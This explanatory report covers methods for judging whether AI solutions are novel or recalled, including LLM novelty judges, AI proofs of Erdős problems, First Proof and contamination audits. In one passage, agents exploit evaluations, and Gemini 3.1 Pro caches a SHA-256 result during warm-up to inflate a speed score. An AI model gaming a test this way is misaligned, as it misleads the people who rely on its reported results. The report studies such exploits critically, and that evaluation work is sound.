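Here the pass rate is 70%, and 25 of the 70 correct answers have no known source. The evaluator should first read the 12 wrong answers that have a close match, to see whether the model gave the solution to a different problem.

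## Can language models judge whether a solution is new?

A person can compare each of 12 wrong answers with its closest match, but doing this for thousands of programs or research ideas would take too long, so researchers increasingly ask a language model to make the comparison. They usually run a search to find the earlier work that most resembles the new solution, then have a model, called the judge, read both and decide how much they differ. Spiesberger and colleagues found semantic duplicates of test problems this way.

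Embeddings can search a large collection with little compute, but they often rank a near-miss above a true equivalent. A language model judge can often tell the two apart, but running it on every document would take too much compute. It makes sense to run the judge only on the documents that an embedding search returns, although it will miss any equivalent that the search leaves out.

### Comparing programs with Kaggle notebooks

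Bhushan, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Discover?*, applied this method to AI agents, programs in which a language model repeatedly plans, writes code and reads the results. The agents worked on ten past competitions from Kaggle, a website for machine-learning contests where many participants publish their code as notebooks. Each competition had between 877 and 3,747 public notebooks. An agent had eight hours per run and could produce up to ten working solutions. The researchers scored the novelty of each solution as follows:

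1. A small language model summarizes the solution and every notebook in at most 200 words, so that coding style matters less.
2. An embedding model finds the notebooks with the most similar summaries.
3. GPT-5 compares the solution with these notebooks on six points, including how it breaks down the problem, its main algorithm and how it represents the data.
4. A point counts as different only if the solution differs from every retrieved notebook on it.
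5. GPT-5 gives a score from 0 to 4. No differences earn a 0, one major difference earns a 2, and a 4 requires at least four differences, including the breakdown and the algorithm.

Suppose an agent predicts house prices by training a neural network on satellite photos. One retrieved notebook uses a neural network on tables of numbers, and another uses decision trees on satellite photos. The method gives no credit for new combinations, so if the solution also matches some notebook on the other four points, it scores 0, even though nobody had combined a neural network with the photos. If the search had missed the second notebook, the use of photos would count as a major difference and the score would be 2.

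### Does the judge agree with people?

Three annotators with machine-learning experience rated 300 solutions on a similar scale from 0 to 4, but they compared each solution with the agent's earlier attempts in the same run, not with the notebooks. Slightly changing a setting earned a 0, while reframing the whole task earned a 4. Bhushan and colleagues use Boden's term P-creativity for this kind of novelty, although an attempt can be new to a run and still repeat something from the model's training data.

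The table shows how well several automatic scores ranked the same solutions.

| Method | Spearman correlation with people's ratings |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 as judge | 0.73 |
| Three other large models as judges | 0.69–0.70 |
| Embedding distance to the nearest earlier attempt | 0.64 |
| A smaller model, GPT-OSS-120B, as judge | 0.54 |
| Share of concepts absent from earlier attempts | 0.51 |

GPT-5 did slightly better than embedding distance. The 95% confidence intervals for their correlations overlap slightly, at 0.68 to 0.78 for GPT-5 and 0.57 to 0.70 for embedding distance. The smaller judge did worse than embedding distance. Removing the examples or other parts of GPT-5's prompt lowered its correlation only to between 0.68 and 0.71.

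This is good evidence that a strong model can recognize a change of approach within a run, but weaker evidence for the scores based on notebooks. Within a run, the judge is given every earlier attempt, at most nine, so it doesn't depend on a search that could miss one. The notebook scores depend on a search through thousands of notebooks and on the judge's six-point comparison, and the annotators' ratings test neither.

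### More novelty, fewer medals

Bhushan and colleagues compared the agents with people whose notebooks had reached medal level.

| Solutions | Average novelty against the notebooks (0–4) |
|---|---|
| People, bronze-medal level | 0.29 |
| People, silver-medal level | 0.52 |
| People, gold-medal level | 0.74 |
| Agents using Qwen3-32B | 0.80–0.84 |
| Agent using GPT-5 | 1.42 |
| Agents' solutions to a different competition | 2.39 |

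The GPT-5 agent's solutions were nearly twice as far from the notebooks as the gold-medal solutions were, but only 21% of its runs reached medal level. Among people, novelty rose with medal level, but for the agents, exploring did not reliably improve results. The researchers examined 92 solutions that were in both the most novel fifth and the worst-performing fifth. In 87% of them, the agent kept refining the same approach, and the typical gain was zero.

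The comparison with people is somewhat uneven. The human averages include only medal-level notebooks, which people submitted after the competition, when they could study what had worked. The agents' averages include all their working solutions, and a poor solution can easily be unusual. Comparing only medal-level solutions from both groups would be fairer.

The last row of the table comes from a check on whether the agents were merely straying from the task. The researchers scored programs written for one competition against notebooks from another that used a different type of data. These programs scored 2.39, well above the agents' solutions to the right problem, so the researchers conclude that the agents' novelty reflects real exploration. The agents were clearly not producing irrelevant programs most of the time. But the check also shows that irrelevance raises the score, so part of GPT-5's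 1.42 may come from ideas that do not suit the task.

None of this tests recall directly, because the comparison set is the public notebooks for one competition, not the training corpus. Suppose nearly everyone in an image competition used neural networks, while an agent used decision trees with hand-designed image features. The agent's solution could score high for novelty even if the model had learned the method from an old textbook. Bhushan and colleagues acknowledge that the models may have trained on the notebooks, but treat the distances as evidence against pure memorization of strategies. That is reasonable for strategies in those notebooks, provided the search works, but a model could have recalled a strategy from a research paper or another competition.

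### Three novel solutions out of 252

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) used a wider standard in *Beyond Final Scores*, counting a solution as novel if its core idea goes beyond established approaches to the task. They gave seven models 36 engineering and research tasks, such as developing models and speeding up programs, with time limits of 2 to 12 hours. They kept the best of three runs for each model and task, which left 252 solutions. Claude Opus 4.8 read the code changes, their history and the agent's journal, then sorted each solution into one of eight categories. People reviewed every solution it had labelled novel.

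The largest group of solutions, 111 (44.0%), stacked several known techniques on a standard approach. Sixteen (6.3%) exploited the evaluation. Only three (1.2%) still counted as novel after the review, and none of these came from Claude Opus 4.7, the model with the highest overall score. In one of the three, Kimi K2.7 Code predicted the next frame of a video by estimating how the picture was moving, shifting it accordingly and correcting the remaining errors. Li and colleagues point out that all three solutions used familiar components in ways that standard approaches to the task would not suggest.

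The two studies do not contradict each other. The GPT-5 judge can give a solution a 2 or more for using a well-known technique that appears in none of the retrieved Kaggle notebooks, but Li and colleagues would class that technique as established. Li and colleagues also kept only the highest-scoring run, which may favour proven techniques over riskier ones.

The figure of three may be too low, because people reviewed only the solutions that the judge had called novel. Their review removed false positives but could not find novel solutions that the judge had put in another category. The researchers also caution that their conclusions, which come from tasks that were scored automatically, may not extend to more open-ended science.

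The exploits are a problem for scores that combine novelty with performance. In another experiment from the same paper, Gemini 3.1 Pro had to speed up SHA-256, a standard calculation that turns a file into a short code. Its program stored the result during a warm-up and returned it during the timed test. The task score rose sharply, although the calculation was no faster. Such a trick can pass the test and differ from every earlier solution, so multiplying novelty by performance would reward it. An evaluator has to check how a program got its score before crediting it with novelty.

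### Tracing research proposals to earlier papers

Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, asked 13 experts to look for similarities between 50 AI-written research documents and existing work. This gave the experts a reason to search for a specific source, whereas earlier studies had asked experts to rate how novel and feasible such ideas were.

"All That Glitters is Not Novel" found that 12 of 50 AI-generated research documents (24%) copied an earlier paper's method or borrowed heavily from earlier work, and the source papers' authors confirmed these cases. Counting unconfirmed cases, the share was 36%. With only 50 documents, the 24% has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. The models that wrote the documents date from 2024, so the figure may not describe current systems.

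This study comes closest to testing recall of any in this section, because the experts looked for specific documents that an output might have reworded. When a proposal follows one paper's method step by step, recall is a plausible explanation, though a match does not prove it.

Gupta and Pruthi also tested whether language models could detect the copying. A model given the source paper recognized the copying 89% of the time, but models that had to search for the source themselves succeeded only 51% to 69% of the time. Most of the difficulty was therefore in finding the right paper.

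### How much does the prompt matter?

Judging whether a research idea is new to its field turned out to be less reliable. Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues (2026), in *Old Ideas, Novel Problems*, tested six language models as judges. To obtain ideas of known novelty, they used submissions to ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference that publishes its reviews:

1. Claude Opus 4.6 extracted the passages in which reviewers affirmed or disputed a paper's originality. A human annotator agreed with its reading of 47 out of 50 passages.
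2. A paper counted as novel if most of its reviewers praised its originality and none disputed it. The conference also had to have accepted it, with an average rating in the top tenth of its research area.
3. A paper counted as less novel if most reviewers disputed its originality and none praised it. It also had to be a rejected paper with a rating in the bottom tenth.
4. The researchers removed experimental results from the abstracts, so that the judges would see only the ideas.

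This gave 154 novel ideas and 145 less novel ones. The researchers then added 154 ideas from Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was given only the name of a research area. They assumed each was less novel than the top-rated paper they paired it with. To check this assumption, a computer science professor compared 30 pairs, including 25 that the strongest judge had got wrong, and chose the human idea every time.

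In one experiment, language models had to choose the novel idea in each pair. One version of the prompt included a sentence explaining that reviewers at a top conference had found one idea novel and the other not. Another version left out that sentence and just asked which idea was novel. On the 154 pairs with an AI-written idea, leaving out the sentence lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy by 52.6 percentage points and changed its answer on 86 pairs (55.8%).

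If a judge gives different verdicts on the same pair, at most one can be right, so the instability is real even if some of the labels are wrong. Differences in writing style do not explain the instability, because it grew when the researchers rewrote all the ideas in a common format.

In another experiment, the judges had to decide whether a single idea was novel. The table gives two judges' macro-F1 scores on the human-written ideas. Macro-F1 weights the novel and less novel groups equally, and a perfect judge would score 100.

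| Prompt | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 80.5 | 66.6 |
| Without the warning about trivial combinations | 73.9 | 76.6 |
| Without any definition of novelty | 81.2 | 61.4 |
| With five abstracts of related work | 80.2 | 72.6 |

Removing the warning lowered one judge's score and raised the other's, so a prompt that works well for one model may not suit another. The scores are also lower than one might expect, since the ideas came from opposite ends of the conference's ratings and should have been fairly easy to tell apart.

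When Sternlicht and colleagues compared ideas from stronger and weaker models of the same family, changing the prompt moved the stronger model's share of wins by up to 29 percentage points. This makes it risky to claim that one AI system has more novel ideas than another.

### Why did retrieval help so little?

The experiment on copied proposals suggests that better searches would solve much of the problem. But when Sternlicht and colleagues gave the judges five abstracts of related work, only some of them improved. The largest gain, in the experiment with pairs, was 16 percentage points.

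The researchers read ten cases in which the abstracts had changed a correct verdict to a wrong one. In one case, the judge had correctly rated an idea novel because it joined two concepts. Given separate papers on each concept, it then dismissed the idea as "a direct combination of existing ingredients." In another case, a judge made the opposite error. It first identified an idea as a broad mixture of known components, then rated it novel because the retrieved papers did not contain the same mixture.

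A more thorough search did not solve the problem. GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer model that was allowed to search for as long as it needed, scored 78. That was 11 points below Claude Opus 4.6 with the five abstracts, and it cost ten times as much. Because the two judges used different models, the comparison does not isolate the effect of the search. However, two purpose-built novelty checkers also scored 8 to 29 points below the cheapest simple prompt when they used the same underlying model.

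The two studies tested different judgments. Finding a proposal's source largely settles whether it was copied, but no single paper can show that an idea is novel. The judge has to decide whether the idea differs enough from the closest work to matter, and more abstracts do not provide a standard for that decision.

### Easier and harder comparisons

This also explains why the judge in the Kaggle study looked more dependable. It compared code with a short, complete list of earlier attempts at the same task, using a rubric with concrete examples. The judges of research ideas had to compare an abstract with a whole literature, much of which they could only recall or search for. The scores based on Kaggle notebooks fall between these two cases, because the collection is fixed but the judge gets only a few notebooks from it.

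The two studies also measured stability differently. A correlation depends on how a judge ranks solutions, not on the scores themselves. If a new prompt added half a point to every score, the correlation with people's ratings would stay the same, but the GPT-5 agent's average would rise from 1.42 to 1.92. The steady correlations therefore do not show that such averages would stay the same under a different prompt. Comparing agents with people under the same prompt is safer, provided that changing the prompt would shift both groups' scores equally.

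To detect recall, evaluators can give the judge a candidate source and ask whether it contains essentially the same solution, which is easier than asking whether the solution is new. The judge that Spiesberger and colleagues used did well on this narrower question, although it was less reliable when the training problem was more general. Evaluators still have to find the candidate source in the training corpus.

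Researchers already use broader novelty judgments to guide AI agents. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), agents invented training methods to reduce unwanted behaviour in language models. Three models with web access then scored each method from 1 to 100 on how much it differed from earlier work and, separately, on how surprising it was. The models had to name the papers they compared it with, so readers can check the comparison. Each model judged every method twice. Using several models and repeating the judgments should reduce the effect of chance.

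In two further runs, an agent could train a model with a new method only if a judge rated the method's surprise above 60. The winning method's novelty score rose from 42 to 66 for power-seeking and from 39 to 64 for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users when they are wrong. In simulated conversations designed to provoke these behaviours, the more novel method worked much better against power-seeking but worse against sycophancy.

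The agents could resubmit rejected proposals without limit, so an unreliable judge had many chances to accept an ordinary idea. If a judge wrongly accepts an ordinary idea 5% of the time and its errors are independent, an agent that submits 20 ordinary ideas has a 64% chance of getting at least one accepted (1 − 0.95²⁰). An evaluator should therefore rescore the accepted ideas with judges that did not help select them.

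## What do AI proofs of open problems show?

Mathematics leaves less to a judge's opinion. A computer can check every step of a proof written in a formal language such as Lean, and mathematicians state their results precisely enough for others to search for earlier versions. If nobody had proved a theorem before a model did, the model cannot have recalled the whole proof.

Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Solvers to Research* that a computer can accept a formal proof of a statement that differs from the intended problem, and that acceptance does not show that the result is new.

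### Thirteen answers to 700 problems

On his website, Thomas Bloom collects mathematical problems posed by Paul Erdős. At the end of October 2025, the site listed 1,105 problems and marked 685 as open, which means only that the site's contributors do not know of a solution. In *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke report that GPT-5 found published solutions to ten problems that the site had not marked as solved. According to Scientific American, AI tools later helped move about 100 problems into the "solved" column, mostly by searching the literature.

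In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) ran Google's research agent Aletheia on 700 of the open problems. An AI system filtered the attempts, and human experts checked the remaining ones for correctness and novelty.

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Problems attempted | 700 |
| Candidate solutions | 212 |
| Technically correct | 63 |
| Correct in a meaningful sense | 13 |
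| No earlier solution found | 4 |

The abstract reports five new answers and eight old ones, but the paper lists four new and nine old. Two of the four new answers each settle a whole problem, and the other two each settle one part of a problem.

A new answer can still depend on published work. For Problem 652, about distances between points in a plane, Aletheia applied a theorem by Pach and Sharir. The researchers could not match the theorem number and year it cited to any published result, and they had to correct the exponents it gave. This looks like imperfect recall of a method, although the answer itself seems to be new.

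For five of the nine old answers, Aletheia found an explicit solution already in the literature. One was Problem 333, which people on social media had briefly celebrated as the first Erdős problem solved entirely by AI. Its solution follows immediately from a theorem that Erdős had published with Donald Newman before he posed the question.

The other four are harder to interpret. Aletheia produced a correct solution, and people later found an earlier one.

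| Problem | Earlier solution | Evidence about recall |
|---|---|---|
| 397 | A 2012 test for choosing China's olympiad team | The two problems are essentially identical |
| 659 | A 2014 blog post that did not cover one case | Aletheia did not open the post during its run |
| 935 | A comment from November 2025 on another problem's page | The comment is later than the base model's knowledge cutoff |
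| 1089 | A remark in a 1981 paper | Aletheia never opened the paper but often mentioned its sequel |

Feng and colleagues searched the agent's logs to check that it had not copied these solutions during the run. The logs don't record what the model was trained on, so the researchers warn of "subconscious plagiarism", in which a model reproduces someone's work without any sign of having consulted it. They consider this very likely for Problem 1089.

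Problem 935 shows that an AI's proof can closely match earlier work without being recalled from it. Aletheia used the same construction as the earlier comment, which the base model could not have trained on. The argument is about as hard as a graduate exercise, so it is unsurprising that two solvers found it separately.

A few forgotten solutions can account for most of a model's successes. Suppose that 20 of 700 open problems have a forgotten solution, and that a model answers 10 of those but only 3 of the other 680 (all numbers invented). Then 10 of its 13 successes are on problems that had already been solved, although these make up fewer than 3% of the set. Feng and colleagues similarly conclude that the problems Aletheia answered had stayed open because they were obscure rather than difficult. A model's success on an obscure open problem is therefore a reason to search the literature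 again.

### An old test question and a new theorem

Problem 397 is about central binomial coefficients. The coefficient C(m) is the number of ways to choose m items from 2m, so C(2) = 6 and C(3) = 20. Erdős and Ronald Graham asked whether there are only finitely many ways for a product of these numbers to equal a product of different ones. Aletheia found a pattern that works for every whole number k from 3 upwards:

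C(k) × C(2k − 2) × C(8k² − 8k + 2) = C(k − 1) × C(2k) × C(8k² − 8k + 1)

For k = 3, this becomes C(3) × C(4) × C(50) = C(2) × C(6) × C(49). We can check this by dividing both sides by C(49). Since C(50) is 3.96 times C(49), the left side becomes 20 × 70 × 3.96 = 5,544, and the right side becomes 6 × 924 = 5,544. Each k gives another solution, so there are infinitely many.

OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro, working with Harmonic's proof system Aristotle, later found the solution too. Then someone noticed the 2012 test question, which a commenter on an online forum had called "too easy". Both systems may have recalled a solution from the web. But students were expected to solve the question in an exam, so a strong model could also have worked it out. The second discovery would be expected under either explanation, so it doesn't help decide between them.

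Nobody has found an earlier solution to Problem 728. The problem is to determine how large the gap a + b − n can be if a! × b! divides n! × (a + b − n)!, with conditions that exclude easy cases. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (Sothanaphan, 2026) reports that Kevin Barreto gave the problem to GPT-5.2 Pro in January 2026 and had Aristotle turn its argument into a Lean proof. The problem was vaguely worded, and this first attempt answered only one reading of it. After the website's contributors agreed on the intended reading, Barreto asked GPT-5.2 Pro to extend the argument, and Aristotle produced a full proof the next day.

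A contributor called KoishiChan, who had often found old solutions to problems that AI seemed to have solved, searched the literature and found none for this one. Sothanaphan notes that no search can rule out an overlooked solution.

The method is less new. It uses Kummer's theorem, by which the number of times a prime p divides C(m) equals the number of carries when adding m + m in base p. In base 2, for example, adding 3 + 3 produces two carries, and C(3) = 20 is divisible by 2 exactly twice. The proof shows that some numbers m produce enough carries for every small prime at once.

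Carl Pomerance had used Kummer's theorem in a similar way in 2015. Sothanaphan notes that the new proof uses a more complicated divisor and handles a run of consecutive numbers whose length grows with m, while Pomerance's result concerned a single number at a fixed distance from m. When contributors asked Pomerance about the proof, he replied within a week that his own argument could probably be modified to give a similar result. He then wrote up a version with slightly stronger bounds.

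Solving Problem 728 counts as generalization under the definition used here, unless Pomerance's theorem is a near-duplicate. The theorem is not a near-duplicate by the criterion that Spiesberger and colleagues applied to benchmark problems, because knowing how to prove it is not enough to solve the new problem. But the step from the theorem to the problem was small for an expert. The mathematician Terence Tao called the result a sign of a genuine increase in capability, but noted that people had located similar results with similar proofs.

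### What the wiki recorded

Tao also started a public wiki to track AI work on Erdős problems. For solutions with little human involvement, it records whether comparable earlier work exists and whether people knew about it beforehand. The wiki is no longer updated, and Jiang and colleagues give its final counts, as of 30 June 2026.

| Category | Meaning | Problems |
|---|---|---|
| AI standalone | Little human involvement, no comparable work found | 57 |
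| AI alongside literature | Little human involvement, comparable work found afterwards | 24 |
| AI building on literature | Little human involvement, comparable work known beforehand | 37 |
| Human–AI collaboration | Significant human involvement | 116 |
| Literature search | AI helped look for earlier work | 77 |
| Formalization | Translation of a proof or result into a formal language | 184 |
| Rewriting | AI helped with the presentation | 9 |
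| Computation | AI helped with calculations | 3 |

The first two categories differ only in whether a later search found comparable work. Ignoring any overlap, they contain 81 problems, and people found such work for 24 of them, or about 30%. That share could rise, because a problem moves from the first category to the second whenever someone finds an old solution.

The wiki's entries don't provide an estimate of how often AI recalls its answers. Even where comparable work exists, it may not have influenced the model, as with Problem 935. The wiki also mixes full solutions with partial, incorrect and unverified ones. Contributors chose what to include, and nobody recorded how many problems AI systems tried and failed to solve.

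### Problems with unpublished proofs

The organizers of First Proof took a different approach. Instead of searching for earlier solutions, they started with questions whose solutions they knew to be private. Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof*, describe the first batch of ten:

1. Each question came up in a mathematician's own research, and that mathematician had already proved the answer in about five pages or less.
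2. The answer had never appeared online, in a talk or in any other public forum.
3. The organizers published the questions with encrypted answers, then released the answers about a week later.

AI systems could search the internet freely because the answers were not online. The organizers had tested about 20 questions on Google and OpenAI models beforehand and used only those for which the models found no earlier answer. Testing them exposed the questions to the companies, although the organizers turned off data sharing for training and kept their own answers private.

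Each First Proof question has a short proof, so a failure shows that the system missed something within reach. A failure on an unsolved Erdős problem shows less, because the problem might be impossible to solve with any known method. But many questions in the first batch of First Proof were lemmas, or intermediate steps in longer proofs, so a model could succeed by applying standard techniques from the field.

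*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) reports that an internal OpenAI model solved about five of the first ten questions, and that a majority of assessors accepted six of Aletheia's answers. In the second batch, at least one of four systems passed on at least seven of the ten problems. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (Jenne, Brown and colleagues, 2026) notes that AI systems solved three problems with arguments that differed from the contributors' own, and that several solutions credited earlier work so poorly that a human author would have faced accusations of plagiarism.

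The organizers released the third batch on 14 October 2026. Five systems had 24 hours to work on ten new problems without human help. Thirty experts then scored the anonymous answers separately for correctness, presentation and attribution. A wrong proof could lose marks, while a blank answer scored zero for correctness.

| System | Problems passed, out of 10 |
|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7 |
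| MerLean | 4 |
| Siege | 3 |
| Humanize | 0 |

A system passed if the experts gave it an average correctness score of at least 0.5, which allowed for small, easily fixed errors. GPT-6 Astra had one call per problem and cost $36 in total, while ProofCouncil's run cost $1,888. With only ten problems, the gap between nine and seven passes could easily be due to chance. But the results are strong evidence that leading systems can prove research-level statements without having trained on the contributors' proofs, since unknown near-duplicates might explain one success but are unlikely to explain seven or nine.

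### Unit distances and the Riemann hypothesis

The contributors to First Proof already knew how to solve their problems, but in May 2026 an internal OpenAI model settled a famous problem that nobody had solved. Erdős had asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that the number is at most n^(1+o(1)), which means that for any fixed exponent c above 1, such as 1.01, all large enough sets of points have fewer than n^c such pairs. The model disproved this by constructing sets with more pairs than the conjecture allows.

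According to Liu, the construction uses a Golod–Shafarevich argument, a known technique in algebraic number theory, and number fields, which extend the fractions with roots of polynomials. Nine mathematicians verified the proof and wrote an explanation of it. Many mathematicians think the method is novel enough for a top journal. The tools already existed, so the new part was using them to build this kind of counterexample.

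The model cannot have recalled the answer, because experts had studied the conjecture for 80 years and a published counterexample would have been well known. Much of its training data about the conjecture probably treated it as likely to be true. The model almost certainly recalled the number theory it used, but mathematicians also rely on established theory, such as that of number fields.

Days later, Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos had independently found a slightly weaker disproof. If it had no hint from the first model, this suggests that the known tools were enough for more than one strong model to find the construction.

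On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the points where a certain function equals zero, which determine how regularly the prime numbers are distributed. It was probably the most famous open problem in mathematics, so an overlooked earlier proof is even less plausible than for unit distances. The method also extends to the generalized Riemann hypothesis.

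It is much harder to say where the methods came from. Alpöge released the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean with a short explanatory note, not as a conventional paper. A Lean proof shows which library theorems it uses, but not how anyone thought of the new steps. The proof of Problem 728 is far shorter, yet its resemblance to Pomerance's work was easy to see only after Sothanaphan translated it into ordinary mathematics. Some of the ideas may also have been Alpöge's, so even a completely new method would not show what Claude could have found alone.

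A method can also come from unpublished work. In August 2026 OpenAI announced results by its model Astra on ten open problems, with Lean proofs for all ten. According to Liu, some specialists suggested that the model might have drawn on their own important unpublished ideas. For example, a mathematician might have pasted a draft into a chatbot, and the text might later have entered a training corpus. The theorem would still be new to the public record, but the model would have recalled the main idea, and a literature search could not show whether this had happened.

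Reusing a known method on a new problem is still generalization, and human mathematicians often do it. But an evaluator who forecasts a model's future results needs to know how much the model added to the known method. A model that can adapt a recent proof, as with Problem 728, may do well on many neglected problems. The unit distance result is better evidence that a model can connect distant fields. Neither result shows that a model can develop a new theory when existing methods fail.

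### Can a model find a recent solution again?

There are too few famous open problems to estimate a success rate, and each is a clean test only until someone publishes its solution. For *OpenFrontiers*, Yao, Wang and Zhang (2026) collected 110 problems that people or AI systems had solved in 2026 and 90 that were still open. They asked whether other models could rediscover the solutions. This test works only if the model did not train on the answer, as with any test based on a training cutoff.

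An AI system had supplied the key mathematics for 55 of the 110 problems, so a model may have learned from a solution even if it was published after the model's training cutoff. For example, a later OpenAI model may have learned from an earlier OpenAI model's solution before it became public. Yao and colleagues therefore calculate a separate "clean" score for each model, which excludes problems that a model from the same developer solved and problems whose solutions appeared on or before the model's cutoff.

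They tested seven models on 40 of the solved problems under three conditions:

- Closed-book, with no access to outside sources.
- Frozen retrieval, with access only to material that was public before 6 January 2026, a week before the earliest solution.
- Live web, where the model could find and read the published solution.

Each model had one attempt of up to three hours per problem, and only a complete Lean proof counted. The table shows results for four models when the researchers prompted them to continue after they stopped early.

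| Model | Closed-book, all problems | Closed-book, clean problems | Live web, all problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-sol | 7 of 40 | 4 of 15 | 27 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 4 of 40 | 3 of 30 | 24 of 40 |
| Kimi-K3 | 3 of 40 | 3 of 33 | 15 of 40 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0 of 40 | 0 of 19 | 2 of 40 |

Most of the successes with live web access were retrieval. In 167 of the 181, the model had opened a source that contained the solution or linked to it. No model solved Erdős Problem 152 in 28 attempts without the live web, but 11 of 14 attempts with it succeeded, all after the model had opened the problem's page or its discussion thread. An evaluator who saw only the finished proofs could have mistaken the retrieved solutions for discoveries.

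The closed-book scores are better evidence of generalization, though they probably understate it. A model may find the right argument but fail to write it in Lean. Some models stopped within minutes, and GPT-6.1-sol solved only two problems before the researchers prompted it to continue. The seven models also did not include the strongest ones of late 2026. But the successes were concentrated on easy problems. Three problems that people had solved with short constructions accounted for 44 of the 53 successes in the closed-book and frozen-retrieval conditions.

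### Conjectures chosen at random

Yao and colleagues chose their problems because someone had solved them, and companies also tend to announce successes. In October 2026 OpenAI released 372 groups of related results, selected from work on about 4,000 problems. Jiang and colleagues caution that the number of results is not a success rate. The most impressive results are also weak evidence of how a model usually solves a problem.

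Jenne and colleagues avoided this selection by drawing 200 recent papers at random and taking one conjecture from each. They gave the conjectures to GPT-5.6 Sol, then passed the unresolved ones to GPT-5.6 Sol Pro and finally to GPT-6 Astra Pro. The models proposed 70 counterexamples and 55 proofs. A new copy of the same model checked each answer, and 84% passed.

Many of the answers were routine. An AI reviewer classified about 60% of the counterexamples from the first two rounds as "off-the-shelf", meaning that a specialist would normally try them. The rest were standard constructions. Five of the six counterexamples from the last round were more original because they combined known ingredients in a non-obvious way.

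Some answers relied on careless wording in the problem. To refute a conjecture about graphs, one model gave a graph with only one point, which it called a "literal counterexample". Whoever posed the conjecture probably meant to exclude such cases. This answer may not appear in any earlier paper, so it could pass a novelty search, but it contributes almost nothing to mathematics.

Some of the proofs followed directly from published results, and nine concerned conjectures that a later paper had already settled. The models could search the web in the first round, so they sometimes found that paper. Even then, three of the nine proofs included an independent argument, so a model can evidently find a solution in the literature and also produce its own.

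Jenne and colleagues warn against treating the 125 proposed answers as solved problems, because the model that produced each answer also reviewed it and may have repeated its mistakes. Random selection makes the sample more representative, but the conjectures came only from recent papers, and some may have stayed open because nobody had yet tried to solve them.

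## How can an evaluator combine the measures?

Most evaluators have to use an ordinary benchmark rather than famous unsolved problems, and they have the model's answers but only limited information about its training data. No single measure is enough to determine how much of a score came from recall, because each one measures something different.

| Measure | Question it answers | Access needed | Typical error |
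|---|---|---|---|
| N-gram overlap | Do the same word sequences occur in the corpus? | The training corpus | Misses rewordings and flags stock phrases |
| Semantic search | Is there a training item with much the same content? | The training corpus and an embedding model | Misses heavily disguised copies and ranks near-misses too high |
| Contamination tests | Did the model train on this benchmark? | Token probabilities or answers, depending on the test | Unreliable for single items, and can mistake a difference in date or style for training |
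| Quality-gated novelty | How far are the correct answers from the closest training text? | The training corpus, the answers and a way to grade them | Makes a standard answer look like recall |
| Judged novelty | Does a solution differ in substance from earlier ones? | The solutions, a collection to search and a strong model as judge | Changes with the judge's prompt and misses sources that the search did not find |
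| Unpublished tasks | Can the model solve tasks that nobody has released? | The model's answers and people to write the tasks | Overlooks an older near-duplicate, or differs in difficulty from the published tasks |

The measures an evaluator can use often depend on access to the training data. *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (Zhang, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) examined 30 models. Developers had released the training data for four of them and published figures on its overlap with test sets for another five. For most of the models, then, outsiders could not search the training data for near-duplicates of individual tasks.

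Contamination tests only partly fill this gap. In their experiments, Lau and colleagues' method detected 89% of the training datasets at a false-alarm rate of 5%, compared with 13% for Min-K% Prob. But this result applies to whole datasets, not to individual tasks.

An evaluator can use unpublished tasks without access to the corpus, but someone has to write the tasks and keep them secret. *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* (PYMNTS, July 2026) reported that NIST, the US standards agency, would test models on datasets that developers cannot see. Researchers and other experts can contribute the data, and developers can submit their models.

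### A worked audit

When the training corpus is open, an evaluator can combine several of the measures. In an example with invented numbers, a model solves 140 of 200 short programming tasks (70%). The evaluator searches the corpus with embeddings, has a language model check the closest matches, and finds near-duplicates of 120 tasks. The tested model solves 96 of the 120 tasks with near-duplicates (80%) and 44 of the other 80 tasks (55%).

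The gap of 25 percentage points may overstate the effect of recall, because the tasks with near-duplicates may be easier. The evaluator therefore also splits the tasks by difficulty.

| Difficulty | Near-duplicate found | No near-duplicate found | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 81 of 90 (90%) | 24 of 30 (80%) | 10 points |
| Hard | 15 of 30 (50%) | 20 of 50 (40%) | 10 points |
| All | 96 of 120 (80%) | 44 of 80 (55%) | 25 points |

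Three quarters of the tasks with near-duplicates are easy, compared with three eighths of those without. This difference in difficulty accounts for 15 points of the 25-point gap. Among tasks of the same difficulty, the gap is 10 points.

The 55% is also not a fair estimate of how the model would do on the benchmark without near-duplicates, because hard tasks are overrepresented among the 80. The full benchmark has 120 easy tasks (60%) and 80 hard ones (40%). The evaluator therefore applies the success rates from the tasks without near-duplicates to this mix:

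adjusted score = 0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 40% = 64%

Evaluators often skip this step. For example, Singh, Kocyigit and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs*, estimate the benefit of contamination by subtracting a model's score on the uncontaminated items from its score on the whole benchmark. In this example, that gives 70 − 55 = 15 points, compared with an estimate of 6 from the adjusted score. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison is only correlational.

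### Where do the difficulty ratings come from?

An evaluator could rate difficulty by how many other models solve each task. NIST has used a more refined version of this idea, a statistical model that also estimates each item's difficulty, to analyse 22 leading models on three benchmarks. However, if the other models trained on the same near-duplicates, some hard tasks will look easy. Suppose this happens to 20 of the 30 hard tasks with near-duplicates. The benchmark then appears 70% easy, and the adjusted score rises from 64% to 68% even though the model's answers have not changed.

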